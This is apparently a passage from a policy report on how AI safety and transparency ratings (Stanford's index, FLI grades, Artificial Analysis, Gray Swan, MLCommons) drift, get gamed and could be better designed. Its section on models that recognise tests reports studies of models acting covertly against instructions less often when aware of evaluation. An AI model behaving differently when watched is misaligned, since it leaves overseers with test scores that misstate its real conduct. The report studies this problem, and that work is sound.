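The rule for outside evaluation also became easier to satisfy. In 2024, Stanford CRFM gave the point only if the outside results were public. In 2025, IBM got a point for naming its testers, two security companies, and describing its arrangements with them, although they report their results to IBM.

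#### More information

IBM told Stanford that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. It also gave the share of staff in each team and a breakdown of the training data by language. Few companies disclose any of this. Outsiders would struggle to estimate or check the cost, so the point depends on IBM's word.

IBM earned one point for computing power in both 2024 and 2025, although its answer clearly improved. The 2024 figure was really a processing speed, while the 2025 answer gave a proper total, 5.66 × 10²³ operations, and explained the calculation.

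The scorers checked whether IBM had answered each question, but not necessarily whether its answers were consistent with each other. IBM reports that it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. If all the chips had run continuously, the total would have been about 2.2 million chip-hours. The chips may have been idle or doing other work for much of that time, but IBM doesn't say so.

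#### Points for having nothing to report

By a rough count, IBM earned 15 points by answering that something did not exist, did not apply, was unknown to IBM or had to stay confidential. Three of those points rest on the single statement that IBM acquired no new human-made data for its model. In 2024, IBM missed four points on the location, pay, instructions and protection of data workers.

An answer of "none" can be useful. IBM earned two points for answering that it doesn't train Granite on customers' prompts, and a business might choose the model for that reason. Other answers are less useful. When Stanford CRFM asked for the five largest government contracts, IBM got the point by saying it could not share customers' details without their consent.

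Without these 15 points, IBM would have about 80, still above Writer's 72. Writer also earned points this way, by telling Stanford that it lacked data on how customers use its models.

IBM also benefited from Stanford's decision to drop some questions. The 2025 list has no separate indicators for the creators of the training data, its copyright status or the personal information in it. IBM had lost points on all three in 2024.

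#### Was it gaming?

In 2025, Stanford gave companies an example of a good answer for every indicator. Wan and colleagues report that almost all of IBM's answers copy the format of these examples. This is consistent with IBM studying how to score well, but the researchers wanted answers that were easier to compare, and IBM filled the format with its own figures. Copying the format would count as gaming only if the answers were false or empty, and nothing in IBM's report shows that it invented any answers.

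The scorers also rejected some of IBM's explanations. When IBM said it had no data on which businesses used Granite most, they replied that it could have ranked customers by revenue. IBM lost its other four points on overlap between training and test data, a repeatable test of its safety measures, use by country, and how often it enforces its usage rules. It admitted that it had not measured the overlap for Granite 3 and promised to do so for Granite 4.

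Stanford CRFM (2025) lists the 95 as the score for Granite 3.3, but IBM's figures for computing power, energy and safety tests are for Granite 3.0, and its figure for running speed is for Granite 3.1. A customer who looks up Granite 3.3 therefore sees a score based partly on earlier versions.

### Who wrote the reports

Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, and Stanford's team wrote the other six from public information.

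| Report written by | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 379 ÷ 7 = 54.1 |
| Stanford's team | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 150 ÷ 6 = 25.0 |

One passage in the paper gives Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta a score of 28, but only the different scores in the paper's table produce the published average of 40.69.

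A company that writes a report can include facts that Stanford's team could never find, such as how it organises its staff. But the companies chose whether to write one, and those with little to hide had more reason to do so. The reports themselves may therefore not account for the whole 29-point difference.

Wan and colleagues checked whether the gap came from who wrote the report by looking at six indicators that depend on something public, such as terms of use or downloadable weights. Stanford's team could find these without a company's help. Companies that wrote their own reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of 6 against 3.5 for the others. At least part of the gap therefore seems to reflect differences between the companies themselves, though six indicators are a small sample.

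Two companies, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but had Stanford write them in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. If authorship alone made a 29-point difference, Anthropic's score should have fallen much further. Anthropic did, however, discuss its draft score at length with the researchers. Its final score of 46 was higher than those of four companies that had written their own reports.

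After the first round of scoring, companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 answers each in discussions with Stanford. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs' rose by 19. A company that assigns staff to respond to Stanford can therefore expect a higher score. The public benefits too if the responses contain new facts, but the score partly measures how much effort a company puts into the index.

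Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to write a transparency report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, though the three highest scorers all do.

### Four editions of the FLI index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four sets of grades since 2024.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
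|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

DeepSeek's FLI grade went from an F to a D and back within a year. Its practices may have changed that quickly, but FLI also changed some indicators between editions, and reviewers are free to weigh the evidence differently. It isn't possible to tell from the grades alone which of these explains the changes.

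#### Anthropic's steady C+

FLI says Anthropic weakened or dropped its pledge to pause dangerous development, but the company's score barely moved over the same period, from 2.67 to 2.66. Anyone who followed only the overall grade would have missed the change to the pledge.

If reviewers had responded to the weaker pledge by lowering one domain from a B to a C+, the overall score would have fallen by only about 0.12 points, which slightly better results in other domains could have offset. If FLI rounds scores down, as its tables suggest, Anthropic would have to lose a total of about 2.2 points, in one domain or across several, to drop below the C+ range.

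Anthropic's grade may have stayed at C+ because reviewers penalised the weaker pledge but rewarded improvements elsewhere, or because they gave the pledge little weight. Either way, the unchanged grade is poor evidence that Anthropic's commitments stayed the same.

#### xAI's missing survey

xAI's score fell by 0.52 in summer 2026, the first edition for which it did not return FLI's survey. The direct credit for the survey, worth about 0.07 points if reviewers weight the indicators equally, would explain roughly an eighth of that fall.

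The other seven-eighths of xAI's drop could reflect worse practice, new criteria, or the loss of evidence that its survey answers would have given reviewers. Meta, by contrast, returned the survey for the first time and gained 0.22, and the same credit would explain about a third of that gain. Neither case shows that the company became safer or more dangerous when it started or stopped answering the survey.

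### Safety tests that follow capability

Stanford's index and most of FLI's grades depend on what companies disclose. Tests of models don't, but they can drift as the models become more capable.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, and compared these scores with the models' results on a range of safety benchmarks. More capable models reliably did better on many of the safety benchmarks, while results on others showed little relationship with capability.

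How much a buyer can learn about safety from a high benchmark score depends on how strongly the benchmark correlates with capability. At a hypothetical correlation of 0.9, capability would account for 81% (0.9²) of the variance in models' scores, so a developer advertising a better safety score might mostly be advertising a more capable model. At a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, capability would account for only 9%.

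When a benchmark's scores correlate strongly with capability, rising scores are weak evidence of extra safety work. The benchmark can still be useful, because a more capable model may give fewer false answers, which benefits its users whatever the cause. The correlation doesn't show gaming either, since the developer may not have tried to raise the safety score. The study predates the Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan ratings, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison for those.

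### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. It measures people's preferences, not safety, but it is the best-known case of developers choosing which test results to publish.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers had tested many private versions of their models on the Arena and published only some of the results. The paper argues that this inflates the developers' scores. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score by 10 points in either direction, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high.

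The Arena's operators replied that testing before release was an announced policy open to all developers, and they disputed some of the study's figures. They also see nothing wrong with a developer choosing the version people like best. This is fair when the versions differ in quality, since customers then get a better model. The score is inflated only to the extent that the chosen version won by luck, and new votes after release should reduce that inflation.

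IBM's answers to Stanford independently confirm that developers could choose whether to publish their Arena results. According to Stanford CRFM, IBM gave the Arena early access to Granite, received the results privately and "can choose to forgo publishing the results publicly". IBM doesn't say whether it ever withheld a result. Stanford added a point to IBM's transparency score for disclosing this arrangement.

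Wan and colleagues warn that leaderboards are often flawed, citing the Arena study. Safety ratings could have the same problem if raters let developers preview results and withdraw a model.

### Models that recognise tests

If models behave differently when someone is testing them, a rater's scores can misrepresent how they behave in ordinary use, even if the rater keeps its questions private and publishes every result.

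In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test conversations from ordinary use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. This shows that they can often recognize tests, but not that they behave differently as a result. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing a change in behavior, finding that models were less likely to act covertly against their instructions when they were aware of being tested.

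To see how this could make a rating drift, suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't.

| Share of test questions the model recognises | Refusal rate in the test | Refusal rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.8% | 90% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 90% |

If a new version recognises more of the test, its score rises by 5.4 points, but it is no safer for the public. This can happen without the developer training it to cheat or the rater changing anything.

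In 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its models may notice when they are being evaluated, which suggests the problem has not gone away. How much it distorts any published rating is unknown. An overall refusal rate can't reveal it, because a safe model and one that refuses only because it recognises the test may get the same score.

### Is commercial use responsible?

Much of the drift in Stanford's index occurred because the raters changed their methods, which they would have done whether or not anyone advertised the scores. The best evidence of a commercial influence on the rest is that companies with different customers score very differently. In 2025, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers averaged 22.5.

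Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risk. If so, a high score helps win sales, which gives companies a commercial reason to disclose more. IBM's record fits this explanation, since it advertised its score of 64 and then gained 31 points. But Amazon also sells to businesses and scored only 39. IBM may have had other reasons to disclose more, such as its decision to release open models, and nobody can know what it would have scored if it hadn't advertised the index.

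The evidence of gaming has the same difficulty. Selective publication, answers modelled on a scorer's examples and better results on capability-related benchmarks could all come from developers chasing scores, but they could also come from developers choosing their best product, following instructions and building more capable models. None of these studies compares similar developers that differ only in how much they gain from a good rating, so none isolates the effect of marketing or investment. There is even less evidence about investment, because no one has yet documented an investor who acted on either index.

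## Which design choices keep a score informative?

A rater can't stop a developer from advertising a good grade, but it controls the grade's formula, the tests, and how long a result stays valid. Each of these choices can limit one way a score becomes less informative. Each also has a drawback, usually that it makes the rating more complex or harder to compare from year to year.

### Aggregation

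The grades that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in July 2026 show how much a company's overall score depends on the formula. The table below applies three rules to the same domain grades, using FLI's grade-point values. FLI uses the plain average. The geometric mean is the sixth root of the product of a company's six values. The lowest-domain rule gives the company the grade of its weakest domain.

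| Company | Plain average | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | F |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | F |

The plain averages differ from FLI's published scores because the letter grades are rounded. The rounding also puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, although Z.ai scored 0.01 higher in the published results.

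Using a geometric mean barely changes the three leaders' scores, but it changes how much they gain by improving in each domain. Under a plain average, one more grade point in any domain adds 0.17 to Anthropic's score. Under a geometric mean, one more point in Existential Safety, its weakest domain, adds 0.24, while one more point in Information Sharing, its strongest, adds only 0.11. Anthropic would then gain about twice as much from progress on existential safety, the hardest problem, as from publishing more documents.

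The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. The index combines health, education and income, and under the old average a country could fully make up for poor schooling with high income. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula also greatly reduced the weight of life expectancy in poor countries, which few readers would notice. With a geometric mean, how much a gain in one component raises the score depends on the levels of all the others, so a rater that adopts one should publish worked examples of the trade-offs.

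Zeros are a bigger problem for AI ratings. Six of the nine companies have an F in at least one domain, which makes their geometric means zero, so Meta and Mistral get the same score. A rater could give an F a small positive value instead, but the result would depend heavily on that value. Meta would score 0.96 if an F were worth 0.3, and 0.80 if it were worth 0.1.

The lowest-domain rule prevents high grades in some domains from offsetting a low grade in another, but it discards most of the evidence. Under it, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, although Anthropic has the higher grade in four of the other five domains. Neither company could raise its overall grade by improving in those five. One harsh reviewer in the weakest domain could also lower a company's overall grade.

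One compromise is to set a minimum for each area a rating covers. B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies companies as B Corps, used to require 80 points on its assessment, which a company could earn in almost any combination. Its 2025 standards replaced the total with minimum requirements in each of seven areas. FLI could keep its average but cap a company's overall grade at C if any domain grade is below C-. In July 2026 this rule would have changed only Anthropic's overall grade, from C+ to C.

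Using a model's lowest score as its overall rating can also reveal weaknesses that a geometric mean hides. The research group EuroSafeAI averages several dimensions with equal weights and gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a B, according to its *Research Output*. The model's listed scores are 49, 93 and 68. Their average is 70 and their geometric mean is about 68, so the model would get a B either way. Its lowest score would give it a D, because the group's scale puts anything below 50 in the D range.

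### Less weight on what companies can easily change

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a mathematical reason to respond less strongly to data that people can manipulate. Their decision-maker might be a bank that sees a credit score and wants its decision to match the borrower's true quality. Borrowers know the bank's rule and adjust their scores accordingly. In the model:

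decision = β × score + a constant

score = true quality + m × β × gaming ability

β is how strongly the decision depends on the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. A higher β gives people more reason to game the score, which makes it less informative.

Part of the decision-maker's error comes from the information that gaming destroys, and the rest comes from responding too strongly or too weakly to the information that remains. The following example uses their model with invented numbers. It sets m to 1 and assumes that true quality and gaming ability are independent, each with a variance of 1.

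| β | Error from lost information | Error from the response | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before anyone games the score, it matches quality exactly, so a naive decision-maker gives it a weight (β) of 1. Once people game it, the decisions are no better than if the decision-maker had ignored the score. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the relationship between score and quality eventually settles on a weight of 0.68. Committing in advance to 0.59 gives the smallest error, because people game the score less when it carries less weight.

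The commitment is hard to keep because, once gaming has fallen, a response of about 0.74 is justified, so the decision-maker is tempted to rely on the score more. Frankel and Kartik also point out that a bank that underuses credit data in a competitive market is at a disadvantage. A single business choosing an AI model is in the same position, but a government could write a weaker response into its purchasing rules.

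A rater can give less weight to indicators that companies can change easily, even though it can't control how strongly customers respond. If FLI halved the weight of Information Sharing, an extra grade point there would add 0.09 to the overall score instead of 0.17. Applied to the July letter grades, this change would lower Anthropic's average from 2.55 to 2.48 and leave the nine companies in the same order. It would therefore weaken the incentive to collect easy points while losing little information about which companies are ahead.

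The model assumes that everything people do to raise their scores is pure gaming, so it leaves out the useful disclosure that a lower weight would discourage. Underweighting a measure is also unjustified if better developers find it easier to score well, because a high score then still identifies them.

### Private and changing tests

Private tests are appealing because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, but changing tests can cause trouble. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by capability, illustrates both points.

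Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of the index on 4 September 2026, within days of GPT-6 Astra's launch. Version 4.3 followed three days later, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, which also gives the two leading models' scores under each version.

| Version | Weight on private tests | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 20% | 66 | 61 |
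| 4.2 | 40% | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 45% | 53 | 53 |

Anthropic's five-point lead disappeared within about a week, although neither model had changed. Harder tests lower everyone's score and narrow the gaps, but that doesn't fully explain the tie. If both scores had shrunk in proportion, Astra would have scored 49 to Fable's 53.

The timing is open to criticism, because a rater that changes its tests during a launch can affect which company can advertise first place. Artificial Analysis said it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through major launches, but that the frontier was moving too fast to wait any longer. It had been preparing parts of version 5 for months. The two new tests in version 4.2 didn't both favour the same company, since Anthropic led one and OpenAI led the other. TRT Haber reports that Astra did better than Fable at terminal-based software work and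 workflow automation, the two areas where version 4.3 added tests.

A rater that decides when to hold back an update and when to release it will always face the question of whether it chose the timing to help a company, though nothing here suggests that Artificial Analysis wanted to help OpenAI. A rater could avoid this question by announcing its revision dates months ahead, or by publishing scores under both versions of the test for a while. Fixing the dates would sometimes leave an outdated test in place, and publishing both scores would double the cost of testing.

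#### How private is private?

Version 5 came out on 28 October with 60% of its weight on private tests. The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* add up to that figure: two tests of office work together contribute 20%, a coding test 15%, a test of factual knowledge 15% and a physics test 10%.

These tests don't all give the same protection. CritPt, the physics test, keeps only its solutions secret. A developer can't get the answers from a public file, but it could still hire physicists to solve the published problems and train a model on their work.

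IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, argues that version 5 removed inflated scores that models had earned on public questions. The gap between the leading model and the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. (Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights.)

The results only weakly support this explanation. According to IT之家, the gap was most striking on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels neither as private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and Kimi scored 37%. At a weight of 10%, that 31-point difference accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. Kimi came first on another public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Harder questions may therefore explain much of the change. To measure inflation directly, a rater would have to write public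 and private questions of equal difficulty and compare each model's results on the two sets.

#### What private tests cost

Outsiders can't look for mistakes in a test they can't see, and mistakes are common. In 2026 Artificial Analysis found that the time limit on one coding test had caused slow but correct programs to be marked wrong. It also corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key of a reading test. A rater can reduce this problem by publishing sample questions, as Artificial Analysis does for its main office-work test, and by releasing questions once it stops using them.

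A rater that tests a closed model through the developer's own service can't keep its questions fully secret, because they pass through the developer's computers. The rater needs either a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions, or enough new questions to make keeping them pointless. A private test also doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested, since a model may identify a test it has never seen before.

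Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index a month after version 5, using public evaluations for four of its five parts. Its safety score may therefore be easier to game than its capability score. Public safety tests also become saturated over time, which means that most models do well and a small lead may depend on a handful of questions. XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions that only sound dangerous, is part of a Stanford benchmark that FLI uses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* marks it as saturated.

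### Comparing scores across versions

Artificial Analysis released six versions of its index between September and November 2026. Readers can learn little from a model's score without the version number. When version 4.0 came out in January, the top models scored 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. By early September, after further changes, Fable scored 66.

Old results are also hard to follow. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using the index in November because version 5 covered only the newest models. The blog datamager reports that Artificial Analysis no longer displays its old leaderboards and that the blogger had to recover them from the Internet Archive. Publishers could easily fix this by keeping every edition online with its date and method.

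A more ambitious solution is to link the versions statistically. The research institute Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on several benchmarks. If one group of models averages 80% on an old test and 50% on a new one, Epoch can allow for the difference when it scores a model tested only on the new one. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Artificial Analysis launched a similar Progress Index alongside version 5.

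Linking works best when all the tests measure much the same ability. Safety is less uniform, since a model that refuses to help with weapons may still cheat on its tasks. A single linked safety scale could hide that difference. Linking can also change past scores, and Epoch's can shift by a few points when it adds new results.

Company ratings can use a simpler method to keep editions comparable. In July 2026, FLI kept 35 indicators from its winter 2025 edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, both in the Current Harms domain. Readers could compare the other five domains across editions more safely than the overall score. FLI could also ask its seven expert reviewers to grade Current Harms twice, with and without the new indicators. This would separate the effect of the new indicators from other changes, but it would give the reviewers more work.

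### Standards, ranks and margins of error

A company's rank can rise just because its rivals' scores fall. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in FLI's July index, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because the next company scored only 0.88.

Absolute standards like FLI's avoid this problem, since a developer that leads a weak field still gets only a C+. But they stop distinguishing companies if every company meets them, and they can drift unnoticed. Reviewers who have seen several years of safety frameworks may expect more for a B than they did at first. FLI could check for this by including an old, anonymised evidence sheet among the new ones and comparing its new grade with the original, though reviewers might recognise the company.

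Scores also need a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a range beside each model's capability score. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scores 153.99, with a range of 151.54 to 158.38. FLI publishes no such range and keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

Suppose four reviewers grade each of the six domains, and their grades typically differ from the true average by 0.7 points, an invented figure. The standard error of the overall score would be 0.7 ÷ √4 ÷ √6 = 0.14, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.28 points in either direction. The ranges for OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) would then overlap, and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud would be too small to be meaningful.

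The real margin could be larger if a reviewer's general opinion of a company affects several of its domain grades, because the errors then won't cancel out as well as the formula assumes. It could also be smaller, because a strict reviewer lowers every company's grade, which leaves the gaps between them intact.

FLI could publish the spread of reviewers' grades without revealing who gave each one. When a domain has only a few reviewers, a range from D to B might still let a company guess, so it would be safer to publish one spread per company, averaged across domains. Even an accurate spread measures only how much the reviewers disagree. If they all rely on the same exaggerated company report, their grades will agree and still be wrong.

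### Separate scores for disclosure, capability and safety

FLI grades disclosure in a separate domain, Information Sharing, but averages it into the overall score. In July 2026 this raised all nine companies' scores, because each did better in Information Sharing than in its other domains on average. Without that domain, Anthropic's score calculated from the letter grades would be 2.40 instead of 2.55, OpenAI's would be 1.98 instead of 2.10, and Mistral's would be zero.

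If a rater published separate scores for disclosure and safety, it would be harder to present a disclosure score as a safety score. The two wouldn't be fully independent, because reviewers also rely on disclosure to judge safety. For each indicator, a rater could distinguish "poor practice" from "no evidence" and publish how often it used "no evidence". A buyer could then see whether a low grade reflects known problems or a lack of information.

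Safety scores also need to be shown alongside general capability. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index with charts that plot one against the other, so readers can compare models of similar ability. This makes it harder for a developer to hide that it leads only because its model is more capable.

Some raters combine safety and performance into one score. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2025) ranks models by their distance from an ideal result in both. A model that scores 90 on performance and 50 on safety has the same average as one that scores 70 on both. Measured in a straight line from a perfect 100 on both, the first is 51 points away and the second is 42, so the balanced model ranks higher. This discourages developers from neglecting safety for performance, but it makes the total a worse signal of safety. If the second model's performance rose to 90, its distance would fall to 32 with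 no gain in safety.

The more scores a rater publishes, the more chances a company has to rank first on one and advertise it. Separate scores are therefore more informative if the rater always displays them together.

### Companies and models that don't take part

A rater that lacks information about a company has to decide how to score the missing items. In a hypothetical example, public evidence covers 70 of 100 possible points, and a company has earned 49 of them. The company scores 49 if the rater gives no credit for the other 30 points, and 70 if the rater assumes the company would do equally well on them. Neither score measures how the company performs on those 30 points. The scores that Leapfrog gave to hospitals that ignored its survey had the same problem.

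The rater could publish the range from 49 to 79 instead. A company with good practices would still have a reason to take part, because it could narrow the range by sending evidence. But a range is hard to fit into a headline, and a secretive company might be content with a wide one. Buyers could respond by using the lower end, provided the rater makes clear that it is a cautious assumption and not a finding.

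Raters should report whether a company answered their survey separately from its grade. FLI's main table already shows which companies returned its survey, so FLI could stop giving credit for this under Information Sharing without readers losing any information.

Coarser grades may also persuade more companies to join a voluntary rating. Frankel and Kartik cite Harbaugh and Rasmusen on this effect. A developer that expects 55 out of 100 may decline if the rater publishes the number, but accept if it would get the same "pass" as better developers. The public then learns less about each participant but more about who takes part. For a rater like FLI, which grades companies without their consent, coarser grades would lose detail for little gain.

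Models can refuse tasks, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Cyber Index test where it scored 0%. Reporting the share of refused tasks separately would let buyers tell whether a low score reflects refusals or a lack of ability.

### Expiry dates and reviews after incidents

FLI's reviewers received their evidence on 3 June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 later that month, and the US government's suspension of the model came too late to count in the company's grades. In December, those grades were still the newest available.

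With an expiry date, readers would know when to stop relying on a grade. A model-level score could expire when the developer replaces the model, and a company-level grade after six months or at the next edition, whichever comes first. Artificial Analysis does something similar on a small scale in its launch article for the Safety Index, where it warns that the results date from the launch and directs readers to the live leaderboard.

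Developers replace models so often that many model-level scores would soon expire. This would inconvenience advertisers, but it would be accurate because the rater hasn't tested the new models. A developer could also try to remove a bad score by releasing a minor update, so the rater should keep expired scores visible until it has tested the new version.

An AI rater could attach a dated note to a grade when an event is too important to wait for the next edition, much as credit agencies put a borrower's rating under review when news might change it. FLI's new indicator for safety incidents covers what happened and how the company responded, but reviewers use it only when they grade the next edition.

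The rater would need to define in advance which incidents lead to a review. Otherwise, companies that attract more press coverage would face more reviews than equally careless rivals. Reviews could also penalize honesty, since a developer that reports its own incidents would be reviewed more often than one that hides them. The rater could reduce that risk by adding a neutral note at first and lowering the grade only after the facts are clear, and by penalizing concealed incidents more heavily.

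### Which kind of drift each choice limits

| Design choice | Drift that it limits | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean or minimum grade in each domain | Effort moves to the domain with the cheapest points | Zeros and cut-offs can erase real differences |
| Less weight on easily changed indicators | Companies game the score as stakes rise | Weaker reward for useful disclosure |
| Private tests | Developers train models on the questions | Outsiders can't find errors; models may still recognise a test |
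| Regular replacement of tests | Questions leak or become too easy | Scores from different versions aren't comparable |
| Linked scales and overlapping editions | Readers mistake a new method for a change in safety | More testing; works poorly if safety has many independent parts |
| Absolute standards | Ranks change because rivals or the list of companies changed | Reviewers' expectations may shift |
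| Margins of error | Companies advertise differences that are due to chance | Shared errors in the evidence stay hidden |
| Separate scores for disclosure, capability and safety | Readers mistake openness or ability for safety | More results for advertisers to choose from |
| Ranges for missing evidence | Companies withhold information selectively | Secretive companies may accept a wide range |
| Expiry dates and reviews after incidents | Old grades support claims about new models or conduct | More work; reviews may discourage honest reporting |

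## Which rules on funding, advertising and oversight limit misuse?

Even a carefully designed score can mislead if the rater depends on the companies it rates or an advertiser quotes only the flattering part. Some AI raters have published rules on these points. The rules for cars, website privacy seals and finance are older and have a longer record of enforcement.

### Who pays for AI ratings and who shapes them

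In its company survey, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks developers about financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency between them and the outside experts who test their models. The same questions are useful to ask about the raters themselves.

The answers can reveal that a rater has a conflict of interest, but not whether its ratings are biased. A rater with a conflict can still publish fair results, and ratings can be biased without one if the test happens to suit one company's models.

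#### Artificial Analysis

The Safety Index launched alongside a list of risks that Artificial Analysis developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which make AI models. The launch article names 24 other organisations as supporters. These include other model makers, such as AI21, Inflection, NAVER and Nous Research, as well as Gray Swan, which publishes the other new model-level rating.

According to Artificial Analysis, these partners identified the harms that concern them most, and the index starts with those. It leaves three of the five broad risk areas for later: data protection, bias, and human-AI interaction, which covers deception, manipulative design and flattery. A company could therefore get a top score for a chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking.

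This choice has an innocent explanation, since the right response in those areas is often a matter of judgement. One rule even works against Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, because Artificial Analysis tests such models without the filters a customer might add. Four of the five evaluations are public, so anyone who suspects favouritism can rerun them.

#### Gray Swan

Gray Swan has closer ties to the companies it rates. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance have used its security services, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. The company raised $40 million at a $200 million valuation. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan also developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

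Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. This stops a developer from buying a particular result, but a bad public result could still upset a client that pays for private work.

Another conflict of interest gives Gray Swan a reason to rate open-weight models harshly. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company offers developers of these models a training method that makes the models' safeguards harder to remove, so a developer whose model does badly on the public tracker is a potential customer.

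The published results don't settle whether either conflict has caused bias. OpenAI did best on reward hacking, which could reflect bias linked to Kolter's board seat or simply good training. Nvidia's open models were among the worst performers, iAfrica reports, although Nvidia had helped develop benchmarks.

A second laboratory with no clients could test for bias by running the same questions. Suppose Gray Swan's clients scored 6 points better than other developers on its tests, and the second laboratory found a gap of 5 points. Only the remaining point could be a sign of bias, and it might be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, so it would have to share them with the laboratory in confidence.

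#### The Future of Life Institute

FLI's main conflict of interest is political, since it doesn't sell services to the companies it grades. It campaigns on AI policy, and its index gives companies credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that FLI organised.

FLI selects its reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". A reviewer with no financial interest in any developer can still have strong views on policy. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation. Yi Zeng is the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, and three of the nine companies graded are Chinese. These facts don't show that either reviewer graded anyone unfairly.

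FLI publishes the reviewers' names and biographies and the evidence they received, but it keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't check whether the campaigners on the panel gave lower grades than the academics.

#### MLCommons

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that gives chatbots a safety grade from Poor to Excellent. It tests each chatbot with 12,000 hidden prompts per language, across 12 hazard categories. Employees of AI companies help develop the benchmark.

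In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons addresses this conflict by pointing out that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that it defines its tests through an open process, and that several outside suppliers write the prompts. Using several suppliers is probably the most useful safeguard, because no single company can then steer the questions. The directors' duty protects the public less, because it binds them to MLCommons' own mission, which includes accelerating AI development.

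For its first release, MLCommons chose the companies of greatest public interest and worked with them to pick the models. It also let sponsors opt in to the public results. A sponsor that expected a poor grade could presumably have declined, so the published results may make sponsors as a group look slightly too good, even if every grade is correct.

MLCommons also believes that companies have little or no long-term incentive to cheat on the benchmark. That would be more convincing if the benchmark were a private development tool, because a developer can gain sales from a better grade once customers compare grades before buying.

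### What companies may say about a grade

Gray Swan lets others cite its tracker if they give credit. MLCommons asks for much more. Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, a company may publicise only official results. When it states its overall grade, it has to give:

- the model that MLCommons tested
- the full name, version and language of the benchmark
- the date on which it looked up the result.

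A company also may not imply that MLCommons endorses its product, or compare its grade with a result from another benchmark.

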